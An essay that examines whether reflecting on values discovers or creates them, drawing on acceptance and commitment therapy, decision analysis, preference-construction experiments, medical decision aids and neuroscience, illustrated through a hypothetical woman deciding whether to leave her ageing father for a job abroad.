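In *Mindfulness, Values, and Therapeutic Relationship in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, Wilson and Sandoz distinguish values from goals. In ACT, a value is a direction that a person chooses and can always move in, whatever milestones she reaches. If Ruth's goal were to move her father to a ground-floor flat, she would achieve it on the day he moved, but being attentive to him is a value she could never finish acting on. Wilson and Sandoz give the example of parents, who go on caring about being good parents even if their children don't do well at school.

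This is a narrower idea of value than the one philosophers use. McLoughlin and Roche (2023) explain in *ACT* that values in acceptance and commitment therapy resemble adverbs. Someone can act patiently or honestly, but nobody can act "parent-ly", so parenting is an area of life in which to act on one's values, not a value itself. A patient in *Adolescents’ experiences of acceptance and commitment therapy for depression*, a boy with severe test anxiety, came to think that he wanted to be a hard worker, and that getting into a good high school might not be the end point. He can act on that value whether or not the school admits him.

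Commitment is ongoing too. Wilson and Sandoz compare it to a breathing meditation, in which the meditator repeatedly brings her wandering attention back to the breath. If Ruth forgets for three weeks to ring her father, her commitment consists in ringing him again.

### The exercises

Gifford, Hayes and Stroshal compiled about twenty exercises for clarifying values. In one, the client writes on a drawing of her tombstone what she would like to have stood for. In another, she imagines the eulogies she would most like to hear. Hontoy and Joussemet (2026) describe a gentler version called "Already 80!", in which students imagine their eightieth birthday party and what friends and family would say about their qualities, their part in other people's lives and the causes they had supported. Ruth might imagine her sister calling her dependable and a colleague calling her curious.

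A eulogy expresses other people's opinions, so this exercise could lead Ruth to describe whatever would earn their approval. To correct for this, another exercise on the list has her consider what she would value if nobody could ever know of her achievements. If she would still want to be curious but would no longer care about having lived abroad, she may have wanted to live abroad to impress people.

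The therapist then helps her to turn her values into actions:

1. Ruth lists her values in each major area of life. Under family, she writes "being attentive to my father".
2. She lists concrete goals that would put each value into practice, such as having supper with him every Wednesday.
3. She lists actions that lead towards each goal, such as asking to swap her Wednesday evening shift.
4. She lists the barriers to each action. She may be embarrassed to ask for the swap, or find it painful to see how frail her father has become.

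Many therapists and researchers also use the Valued Living Questionnaire, in which a person rates ten areas of life on a ten-point scale, first for importance and then for how consistently she acted on her values in the past week. Some of Ruth's ratings might be:

| Area of life | Importance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 9 | 4 |
| Work | 8 | 7 |
| Friends | 6 | 5 |

The largest gap is for family, so she might start there. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Inpatients with Psychosis (the REACH Study)* describes a similar procedure, in which the therapist points out where a patient's daily actions depart from his values, and the two of them write a plan together.

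The "Coke and 7-Up" exercise is meant to separate choosing from reasoning. The therapist explains what a choice is, asks the client to choose one of the two drinks, and then asks why she chose it. Suppose Ruth says that Coke has more flavour. That is a reason, so the therapist keeps asking for as long as she gives reasons. Eventually she may say that she simply chose it. The therapist can then suggest that she could choose to be an attentive daughter in the same way, without first having to prove that she ought to be one.

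Engle's account of ACT suggests why a therapist might distrust reasons. Other people demand sensible explanations for what we do and reward us for giving them, so we learn to produce explanations that fit our picture of ourselves. If Ruth thinks of herself as adventurous, she will easily find reasons to go. But the drink exercise shows less than it seems to. People can choose a drink without a reason because hardly anything depends on it, whereas Ruth's decision affects whether her father will be lonely. She may also have chosen Coke because she prefers the taste, in which case her first answer was correct. And if she had no reason, she may only have been picking, as with Carlsmith's identical tins.

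### How stating a value could change what one wants

ACT therapists have a theory of why these exercises should motivate people. Behaviourists explain actions by their consequences, and call a consequence a *reinforcer* if it makes the action that led to it more likely in future. But people also act on consequences they have only heard about, as when someone gives up smoking to avoid an illness she has never had. Behaviourists call this *rule-governed behaviour*. Stapleton, McCloskey and McHugh (2025), in *Follow, Flex, and Flout*, distinguish three ways in which rules work:

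- *Pliance* is following a rule because other people reward obedience. Ruth visits her father because her sister has told her to and will ask whether she went.
- *Tracking* is following a rule because it describes correctly what the action leads to. She visits because he eats better when he has company, which would be true even if nobody had told her.
- *Augmenting* changes how rewarding or unpleasant a consequence is. One of Stapleton and colleagues' examples is the statement "preparing balanced meals is how I take care of the people I love".

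Values belong mainly to the third kind. If Ruth tells herself that cooking for her father is how she looks after him, she may find it more rewarding than when she thought of it as a chore. Hunger makes food more rewarding by changing the body, but here the change comes from what Ruth tells herself. According to Engle, merely stating a value may increase a person's motivation to act on it. This is also why ACT therapists insist that values be freely chosen. Someone who studies only to avoid disappointing her parents is following a rule under threat, and she may pay little attention to whether she finds the work rewarding.

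If this theory is right, someone who clarifies a value partly creates the motivation she seems to be reporting. Suppose staying is worth 50 to Ruth and the post is worth 44. Staying rises to 60 if she states that she wants to be attentive, whereas the post rises to 54 if she instead states that she wants to be adventurous. Her choice could then depend on which value she stated. She could also foresee either change, which the reflection principle rules out for someone who is only learning her tastes. However, Stapleton and colleagues describe the effect of such statements as temporary, so a value stated once in a therapist's office might make little difference to a three-year decision.

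Direct evidence for the theory is limited. Criddle, Malvini and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned in Digital Health Promotion*, describe an experiment in which people attending ten cycling classes had higher heart rates when they saw a statement of their own motives than when they saw an instruction such as "push through your heels". This suggests personal statements can increase effort, but one of the statements was "to fit into my skinny jeans", which in ACT is a goal rather than a value.

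*Using Equivalence-Based Instruction to Teach Value-Congruent Action Identification to Autistic Teens* (Chastain and Dixon, 2026) tested a different part of the theory by teaching three autistic teenagers to link actions to outcomes, and those outcomes to their own values. Two of the three could then name actions that suited a value without having been taught that link, and the third could partly do so after extra training. The study shows that people can work out verbal connections between values and actions, but it didn't measure what the teenagers wanted to do. Stapleton and colleagues add that there has been little research on the three kinds of rule-following, and that it isn't yet clear whether they are distinct.

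### What a utility function could represent

Suppose Ruth chooses to be attentive to her father. She could do this by visiting him every week or by ringing him every evening from abroad, so the value doesn't rank staying near him above moving away. It does favour some ways of staying over others, since she could live twenty minutes away and hardly listen to him. A utility function, by contrast, has to rank whole outcomes.

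The difference is smaller than it looks, because a utility function can cover how Ruth acts as well as what results. In Jeffrey's framework, "Ruth rings her father and listens to him" can have its own utility. The function can also represent a direction that has no end. We could give Ruth one unit for every day on which she is attentive, and no total would count as finishing.

But Ruth may not accept what adding up days implies. If neglecting her father for a year let her be attentive on 400 extra days later, her total would be 35 days higher. Someone committed in Wilson and Sandoz's sense returns to her value when she notices that she has strayed, and wouldn't plan to stray for a year to raise the total. We could subtract something for long periods of neglect, but Ruth would have to think about what being attentive means to her before she could say how much.

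ACT also differs from decision theory in what it treats as a choice. A decision theorist derives the best option from Ruth's utilities and probabilities, whereas an ACT therapist wants her to choose her values without deriving them from anything. But both views hold that reasoning stops at Ruth's most basic ends, which they leave open to choice. On the formalist reading of decision theory, her utilities only summarise her preferences and can't justify them. Gifford and colleagues list an ACT exercise called "Your values are perfect", in which the therapist points out that values can't be evaluated, so they can't be what is wrong with the client.

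A utility function can represent what Ruth has chosen, but not her choosing it for no further reason. The closest model is Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen worldviews, but in that theory Ruth adopts an outlook by calculating how much utility it will bring. An ACT therapist would call that a reasoned decision and ask her why again.

Utility functions have a clear advantage when values conflict. Although Ruth's ratings of 9 for family and 8 for work resemble weights, they don't specify how much interesting work would make up for a month away from her father. The therapist uses the ratings to find which of her values she is neglecting. This helps her decide whether to ring her father this week, but not whether to take the post. Raising her consistency score for family might also lower her score for work. For people who hesitate, Gifford and colleagues use an exercise which points out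 that not choosing is also a choice. This is true, since the foreign hospital will withdraw the offer if she doesn't answer, but it doesn't help her decide which option to take. In effect, ACT encourages her to act while her preferences are still incomplete.

The last difference concerns avoidance. Ruth may say she is staying out of devotion when she is really staying because she dreads being alone in a strange city. Wilson and Sandoz describe a divorced father who finds his memories of the divorce so painful that he neglects his children, although he values being a parent. His avoidance brings relief in the short term but does harm in the long term. If we inferred his utility function from his behaviour, he would seem to care little about his children. For this reason, Gifford and colleagues recommend returning to values work after the client has learned to accept unpleasant feelings and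 no longer lets avoidance guide her choices.

A utility function could represent the distinction if we described the outcomes finely enough. Suppose 10 of the 50 units that Ruth assigns to staying come from relief at escaping the dread. Without the relief, staying is worth 40, and the post, at 44, ranks higher. But expected-utility theory doesn't require her to leave the relief out, because relief is a consequence like any other. If she has overestimated how long it will last, she has made an ordinary mistake about the future, which a decision theorist can also correct. If it would last and she still doesn't think it should count, she is making the kind of judgement Watson had in mind when he distinguished what people value from what they most strongly desire.

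Avoidance can be hard to tell from a value. Wilson and Sandoz point out that knowing what someone values also tells us what can hurt her, so Ruth's pain at the thought of leaving may be a sign that she loves her father. An ACT therapist therefore wouldn't tell her to ignore the pain, but might ask what she would do if she were willing to feel both the pain of leaving and the dread of being alone. Another of the adolescent patients concluded that she most needed to act courageously, not to reduce her anxiety, and said this made her feel she had a choice about her life.

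### Trials of values work

Borgogna, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-cultural incremental effects meta-analysis of acceptance and commitment therapy for depression*, combined the results of controlled trials of ACT. Hayes, in *Don’t Chase Mood. Build a Life*, reports that the meta-analysis covered 263 studies with 21,830 participants. ACT reduced depression by about four fifths of a standard deviation when therapists were treating depression, and by about two thirds when they were treating something else. It had only a small advantage over active treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, but a much larger one over waiting lists. Better studies tended to find weaker effects.

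Results for chronic pain are similar. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for patients with chronic pain* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that ACT reduced how much pain interfered with people's lives by half a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.66). This is good evidence that ACT helps people, but participants received all its parts together, so it doesn't show that clarifying values made the difference. Researchers often don't measure values. In *Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* (2026), another meta-analysis of chronic pain trials, 38 studies supplied data on acceptance immediately after treatment and only four on values.

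A few experiments have tested values work on its own. Engle divided 236 people from an online pool into three groups. Two groups wrote about a topic of concern to them and responded to statements such as "It is important to take care of people who are less fortunate". One of these groups also rated how well their recent behaviour matched their values. The third group wrote about time management. Engle later gave everyone a chance to donate part of their earnings to charity. People in both values groups were more likely to donate than those in the third (p = 0.008 without the rating task and p = 0.01 with it). The rating task made no further difference.

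This is evidence that a short exercise can change what people do, not only what they say. But people who have just read that it is important to care for the less fortunate may give because they think the researcher expects it, which is called pliance in ACT. The exercise also suggested the value to them, so the result is only weak evidence about whether it helped them find or choose their own.

Criddle and colleagues avoided this problem by letting students write their own reasons for looking after their health. The students heard a four-minute recording about values, then received what they had written by text message every morning for ten days. A comparison group received health advice instead. Among the 107 students in the analysis, those who had worked on their values didn't improve their diet, sleep, exercise or drinking any more than the others. They reported a greater increase in awareness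 of their values, rating it 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 in the comparison group.

Several things may explain the lack of effect. Nearly half the students dropped out, and many of those who stayed wrote down goals, such as going to bed at ten, instead of values. The most important comparison, which concerned the area of health each student cared about most, included only 74 students. But the results for health in general came from a sample of nearly the planned size, and suggest that people can become more aware of their values without acting differently. *A Scoping Review of the Relationship Between Psychological (In)flexibility* describes a similar result from a diabetes trial, where a values-guided component made no significant difference to snacking or sleep.

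Hontoy and Joussemet tested whether ACT changes what people say is important by randomly assigning 137 university students to a five-session course or a waiting list. The course leaders taught no particular values, but after the course, students who had been offered it gave less importance to wealth, fame and image than those still waiting. Their average rating of these goals fell from 3.12 to 3.01 on a seven-point scale, while the average on the waiting list rose from 3.18 to 3.25. The importance of close relationships, personal growth and helping others didn't change significantly, perhaps because it was already above 6. Students offered the course also reported more fulfilling lives.

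These changes are small, and over a third of the students offered the course didn't complete the final questionnaire. Hontoy and Joussemet think reflecting may have shown students that wealth and fame mattered less to them than they had supposed. But after five sessions in a group discussing what really matters, the students may also have learned which answers sound better. Attending more sessions made no difference to the results, which is surprising if the reflection itself produced the change.

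Two other trials raise doubts about whether ACT reliably leads people to live by their values. In *An internet-delivered acceptance and commitment therapy program*, a trial with students in the Middle East, participants scored slightly higher than a waiting-list group on the Valued Living Questionnaire, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Morrison (2016), in *Effects of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy on Impulsive Decision Making*, gave 40 adults either eight sessions of ACT or no treatment. The therapy reduced problem behaviour and obstacles to living by their values, but it didn't significantly increase their progress in living by them.

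Morrison also measured how strongly people preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later, which an economist would treat as part of their utility function. ACT didn't change this preference, though with so few participants the trial could easily have missed an effect. The result is compatible with the idea that ACT changes how people act when they feel an urge without changing how much they discount future rewards.

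### Criticisms of ACT's account

McLoughlin and Roche accept that acting on one's values helps people, but they complain that psychologists have done almost no research on how to clarify those values. Therapists use eulogies, card-sorting tasks and similar exercises because clients like them and seem to benefit, but the exercises are largely untested. A client might therefore work hard at living by values that she only wishes she had, or that her family has pressed on her.

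Existing questionnaires can't easily detect this mistake, because many of them combine knowing one's values with acting on them. One scale groups "I make choices based on my values" with "I have values that give my life more meaning". McLoughlin and Roche also warn that clarifying values could do harm, since every ideal is also a standard one can fail to meet. If Ruth decides that she wants to be attentive and then looks back over the last two years, she may feel worse than before.

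Hayes's view of the evidence suggests one reply, that being aware of one's values helps much less than acting on them. In one of his early studies, some depressed clients tracked their pleasant activities and others tracked their moods. The first group's moods improved more than the second group's activities increased. If action matters most, Ruth could try out a value by acting on it for a few weeks and noticing whether it seems worthwhile, without being certain of it beforehand. This is sensible advice for having supper with her father on Wednesdays, but it is less useful for a three-year post.

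The criticism also has a difficulty of its own, since researchers would need to know people's values to test whether an exercise clarifies them correctly. McLoughlin and Roche assume that there is something to know, because temperament limits what a person can value. But if Ruth creates a value partly by stating it, there may be no earlier value for her statement to match. Researchers could still check whether she gives the same answer a month later or in private.

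Their other criticism is of *functional contextualism*, the philosophy behind ACT, according to which a statement is true if it helps someone achieve her goals. McLoughlin and Roche argue that this allows any means to any end. If a therapist steered a client towards a topic because he wanted to publish an interesting case, and it worked, then by his own philosophy he would have done nothing wrong. Ruiz and Roche (2007) raised a similar concern in *Values and the Scientific Culture of Behavior Analysis*. A defender of ACT could answer that therapists must follow professional codes of ethics. McLoughlin and Roche reply that someone who judges everything by whether it serves his goals will judge the code that way too, and may follow it only when he might be caught.

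ACT's founders deliberately gave it no built-in set of values. As McLoughlin and Roche report, Hayes wanted to avoid dogmatism, and ACT therapists aren't supposed to teach their clients which values are correct. This protects Ruth from a therapist who thinks that daughters should stay at home. McLoughlin and Roche concede that abuses are probably rare, because most people share many of their core values. They go too far when they claim that a functional contextualist would have to regard the manipulative therapist's conduct as moral, because she could value honesty herself and condemn him for lacking it.

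But she couldn't show him that he had chosen the wrong values, and a therapist would face the same limitation with Ruth. An ACT therapist can ask whether Ruth is trying to please her sister or to escape her dread. If she is doing neither, and freely chooses a life in which her father hardly matters, the therapist has no further grounds for telling her she has made a mistake. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would at least test Ruth's desires against the facts.

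## Does reflection find values or make them? The evidence

If Ruth already has a settled view of how much her father's company matters compared with interesting work, different ways of asking her should produce roughly the same answer. If she forms a view only when someone asks, her answer is likely to depend on how they ask. She might also have settled views about only some things, in which case the method would affect only some of her answers. Decision analysts, who question people about their values professionally, have encountered this problem.

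### How decision analysts elicit values

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney advises people to work out what they want before they look at their options. An analyst using his method asks Ruth to list everything she cares about in the decision and explain why each item matters. If she wants a higher salary to pay for a carer for her father, the salary is a means and his comfort is closer to an end. She then arranges her ends in a *value tree*, in which a broad value such as "family" branches into narrower ones such as "time with my father" and "not overburdening my sister".

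People find it difficult even to list their objectives. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney asked people to write down their objectives for decisions such as choosing an internship, and then showed them a longer list. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they now said were relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had written down. They may have recognised values they already had. But it is easy to agree that a sensible objective matters, so some people may have adopted objectives as they read them.

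To compare the values on the tree, analysts often use *swing weighting*. Ruth first decides what 0 and 100 mean for each value and scores both jobs on these scales:

| | 0 means | 100 means | The post | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with her father | One visit a year | Every day | 20 | 80 |
| Interesting work | The dullest job she would take | The most absorbing she can imagine | 80 | 30 |
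| Savings over three years | Nothing | $60,000 | 70 | 20 |

The analyst then asks her to imagine a job that scores 0 on all three, and to say which score she would most like to raise to 100. She chooses time with her father, so that swing gets 100 points. She thinks the swing in work would be 80 per cent as good and the swing in savings 20 per cent as good, so they get 80 and 20 points. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Taking the post is then worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 49, and staying is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 54. If she had given work 100 points instead of 80, the two options would have tied.

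The analyst asks about swings because "How important is money?" has no clear answer until someone says how much money. If 100 meant savings of $120,000, the savings scores would halve to 35 and 10, and Ruth should double the points for that swing to compensate. But Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. If Ruth left the savings swing at 20 points, staying would lead by 7.5 instead of 5, although nothing about either job had changed. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt also found in *Effects of Splitting Attributes on Utility Weights* (1988) that people give a value more weight in total when the tree divides it into parts.

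Swing weights don't cover attitudes to risk. For those, analysts use the *standard gamble*, the lottery procedure that gave Ruth a utility of 3/4 for staying. It also has rival versions, in which the analyst either fixes the sure outcome and varies the odds of the lottery, or fixes the odds and varies the sure outcome. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker compared the two in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) and found that the same people's answers were systematically inconsistent between the two versions.

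Analysts usually treat such inconsistencies as measurement errors. They ask the same question in several ways, point out conflicts between the answers and invite the person to resolve them. This is good practice if the person already has values to measure, but otherwise the analyst is helping her decide what she values.

### Answers that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced the best-known evidence that people may have no settled preferences to measure. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People chose between the bets in each pair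 and later named a price for each bet separately. Of 173 students in the first experiment, 73 per cent put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students hadn't been trying, or that the experiment had some other flaw. They ran their own version with real money and controls for a list of alternative explanations, and reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that the reversals persisted.

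Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds. If so, asking Ruth how much salary would make up for a month away from her father may make her think more about money than asking her to choose would.

Someone who believes preferences are fixed can reply that one of the two methods is biased and the other reveals what people really want. That may be right, but the experiments don't show which method is unbiased. Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference when they need one, using whatever strategy suits the task.

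Baruch Fischhoff took a more moderate position in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). He describes one view on which people have an answer to any clearly worded question about their values, and another on which they have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. He thought people are more likely to have ready answers when an issue is familiar, they have lived with the consequences of similar choices, and their different roles favour the same answer. Ruth probably knows whether she likes night shifts, but she has never left an ageing parent before, and she is drawn to different answers as a pharmacist and as a daughter.

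### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Preferences that people construct can still look orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The students seemed to know which they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

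The students might have been unsure how good the products were. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues first played 132 people a harsh, high-pitched sound for 30 seconds, so that they knew what they were pricing. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When everyone stated the lowest payment they would accept for more of the sound, the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. The gap didn't close over nine rounds. People in all groups wanted more for longer sounds, with averages of 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute.

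The researchers suggest that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices. If the first price she is asked about falls within that range, she answers somehow, then treats her answer as a precedent. To test this, they played 44 students three different unpleasant sounds and asked about one price with each, going from 10 to 50 to 90 cents or in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had met the same three numbers. Those who started with 90 cents still asked for more than those who started with 10 (63 cents compared with 45). If the students had treated the numbers as information about a fair price, the order shouldn't have mattered.

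This is a problem for anyone who takes consistency as a sign that reflection finds values. Ruth began by accepting any weight for adventure from 0.3 to 0.6. If an early question led her to settle on 0.35 and she kept to it, her later answers could satisfy every axiom. An analyst could then fit a utility function to them, but a different early question might have led to a different function.

However, one result suggests that not everything was arbitrary. In an experiment with longer sounds and higher payments, people with social security numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and those below it for $3.55. They then ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their social security numbers had no detectable effect on its rank. People may have known how unpleasant the sound was but not how to convert unpleasantness into money, which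 would make their valuations partly discovered and partly constructed. This doesn't help Ruth much, because the question she can't answer is also about a rate of exchange, between her father's company and her work.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. These people would lack even the ordering that the keyboard buyers had.

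Later work has found weaker effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List (*One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*) tried to repeat one of the experiments with sounds and concluded that it had failed to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, 2013) replied on the blog Data Colada that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (*Anchoring in Economics*, 2020) combined 53 studies of how an arbitrary or irrelevant number affects what people will pay or accept. They found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. The effect was weaker when the number was openly random and when people were selling instead of buying, but paying people according to their answers made no clear difference.

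*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that arbitrary numbers have a large effect on numerical judgements, even after correction for unpublished null results. But many of those judgements concern facts, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, and *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the results for preferences as inconsistent. The evidence therefore supports the claim that valuations are partly arbitrary, but a threefold difference in price is probably not typical.

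### When people reconsider their choices

The people in these experiments had little opportunity to think again. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people that opportunity. They first used coloured circles to explain six axioms of choice, including transitivity and independence, and asked people whether they wanted each axiom to choose for them. Around 85 per cent accepted each one. Only about 10 per cent accepted the opposite rules, so most weren't just agreeing to whatever the researchers proposed.

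The participants then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it just as often as those who hadn't. The researchers then showed participants where their choices had violated axioms they had accepted. In 47 per cent of these 468 cases, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom. They gave up the axiom in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

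That conclusion holds for some axioms better than others. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to test whether people were more likely to revise their choices to fit a real axiom than to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence of this only for transitivity and for the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They repeated the test of that rule online with 451 people. Those who had accepted the rule but broken it revised 21 per cent of their violations to fit it, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite.

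Bayle and colleagues found no such difference for independence, an axiom that preferences must satisfy to fit expected utility. They suggest that people may reject this axiom, or may find it too complicated to notice when they break it. The methods also differ in what they ask people to think about. As *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) explains, Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced the axioms in the abstract before anyone chose, while Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse confronted participants directly. Humphrey and Kruse found that people still violated independence after reading an argument for it.

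Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Whenever a student chose differently in two situations that expected-utility theory treats as the same, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They also asked about consistent pairs, to check whether students would change their answers just because someone had questioned them. Students revised 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones.

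Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure. Among them, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 per cent of those possible to 8.4 per cent, and circular preferences from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. The students still let their choices depend on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option, which recalls Maurice's feeling that staying at home is different after refusing the mountains.

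The fall in inconsistency shows that people often want their choices to fit together. It doesn't show that they found preferences they already had, because people who construct preferences can also make them consistent. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised their choices, the students said in 45.7 per cent of cases that their first choice had been a mistake, and in 38.4 per cent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret both answers as signs that the students had come to understand their preferences better, but the second can equally be taken literally, as a report that the questions changed the students' preferences.

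A better test is whether someone who reflects on two occasions reaches the same answer. The students' choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1 per cent of the time before reconsideration and 72.2 per cent afterwards. Reconsideration brought the answers slightly closer together, as the discovery view predicts, but more than a quarter of the choices still differed. Some students may have been nearly indifferent between the options. There was also no clear overall shift towards or away from risk, which fits the idea that people can't predict which way reflection will move them.

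### When thinking changes the liking

People also revise their valuations while making a single choice. In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (2020), Douglas Lee and Jean Daunizeau asked participants to rate foods and say how sure they were of each rating. Participants then chose between pairs of foods and rated everything again. Ratings tended to rise for chosen foods and fall for rejected ones, especially when the choice was hard and people had been unsure of their initial ratings. People were also surer of their ratings afterwards.

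Psychologists had long explained such changes as people justifying a choice they had already made. Lee and Daunizeau think much of the change happens before the choice, as people refine their valuations until they feel confident enough to choose. In *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* (2021), they propose that people keep thinking for as long as the likely gain in confidence is worth the effort, much as in the costly contemplation model. In this account, thinking makes a valuation more precise and may also raise or lower it, though the person can't predict which.

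Similar ratings could appear even if nobody's liking had changed. Keith Chen and Jane Risen explain why in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Suppose Ruth gives two foods the same rating because she rated one of them carelessly. She is then likely to choose the one she likes more, and her next ratings are likely to show the difference. Researchers therefore have to compare the change in ratings with the change they would see if people rated everything twice before choosing. Even a larger change would not by itself show whether people had remembered more about how the foods taste or had formed a new liking.

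Reflection can also make choices worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked by quality. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. Students can reasonably disagree with experts about jam, but a later experiment by Wilson and colleagues, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), used a better measure of quality, the students' own satisfaction. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than those who hadn't.

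John McMackin and Slovic found a similar effect with different materials in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000). Giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of a river. This suggests that the effect depends on the task, and the study is not evidence that reflection is generally harmful.

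On the discovery view, the students who analysed their reasons already liked some posters more than others, but talked themselves out of that preference because some features are easier to put into words. On the construction view, they formed a new preference from those reasons, and it didn't last. Either way, how Ruth reflects matters as well as how long she reflects. If she finds it easier to explain the appeal of the work than the appeal of an ordinary evening with her father, writing down her reasons may make her more likely to choose the post.

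### Values clarification in medicine

This question matters to doctors when the best treatment depends on what a patient cares about. A man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, which can leave him incontinent, and monitoring, which means living with an untreated cancer. A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options and their risks. Many also include values clarification exercises, such as rating how much each side effect matters or weighing the pros and cons on a scale.

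Trials of ACT measured whether people lived by their values, but medical researchers usually measure whether patients' choices match their values. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Dawn Stacey and colleagues combined 209 randomised trials. Patients who used a decision aid were about 75 per cent more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. They also felt clearer about their values, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. But decision aids also provide facts, and patients who learn that an operation often causes incontinence may choose differently without thinking any more about their values.

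Holly Witteman and colleagues examined values clarification itself in *Clarifying Values* (2021). Clarification reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by about 4 percentage points. It also reduced *decisional conflict*, a measure of how uncertain, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a decision, by a fifth of a standard deviation. Both effects were small. Methods that calculate how well each option fits the patient's ratings, as swing weighting does, matched choices to values better than other methods did.

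A closer match between values and choices is hard to interpret, because researchers take the patient's values from her own ratings. Someone who rates avoiding surgery as very important and then declines surgery counts as having chosen well. The exercise may have helped her act on priorities she already had, but her ratings and choice would match just as well if she formed those priorities during the exercise, or if she was already leaning against surgery and adjusted her ratings to suit. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask about her values before the exercise, in a different way, and again some months later.

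One trial did follow patients for longer. Deb Feldman-Stewart and colleagues gave men with early prostate cancer either information alone or information with values clarification exercises (*The Impact of Explicit Values Clarification Exercises in a Patient Decision Aid Emerges After the Decision Is Actually Made*, 2012). The exercises made no difference to decisional conflict at the time, but a year or more later the men who had done them reported less regret. That is a good reason to offer the exercises, but it doesn't show that the men had found values they already held, because one would also expect less regret if they had formed firm values and kept to them.

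### Does the brain store values?

Looking for Ruth's values in her brain might seem to settle the matter. Many neuroscientists hold that the brain gives each option a value on a single scale, a "common currency", and then compares the values. They have found that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, rises and falls with how much a person or animal seems to want an option.

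Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that this evidence is weak. Researchers can't observe value directly, so they infer it from choices and look for brain activity that varies with it. But the same activity might reflect attention, a planned movement or how vigorously the animal is about to act, all of which also vary with value. If researchers also allow an option's value to change with whatever the animal has just eaten or looked at, they can explain any choice, and the idea of value adds nothing to the explanation.

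People can also choose without a common currency. Someone using the *priority heuristic*, for example, compares two options on one feature and goes on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. This rule reproduces several well-known patterns in risky choice, including the Allais paradox. An animal can also learn which action to take in a situation without learning what each outcome is worth. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does. On their account, a person can keep making the same choice without consulting a stored value, because her way of deciding may tend to produce the same result.

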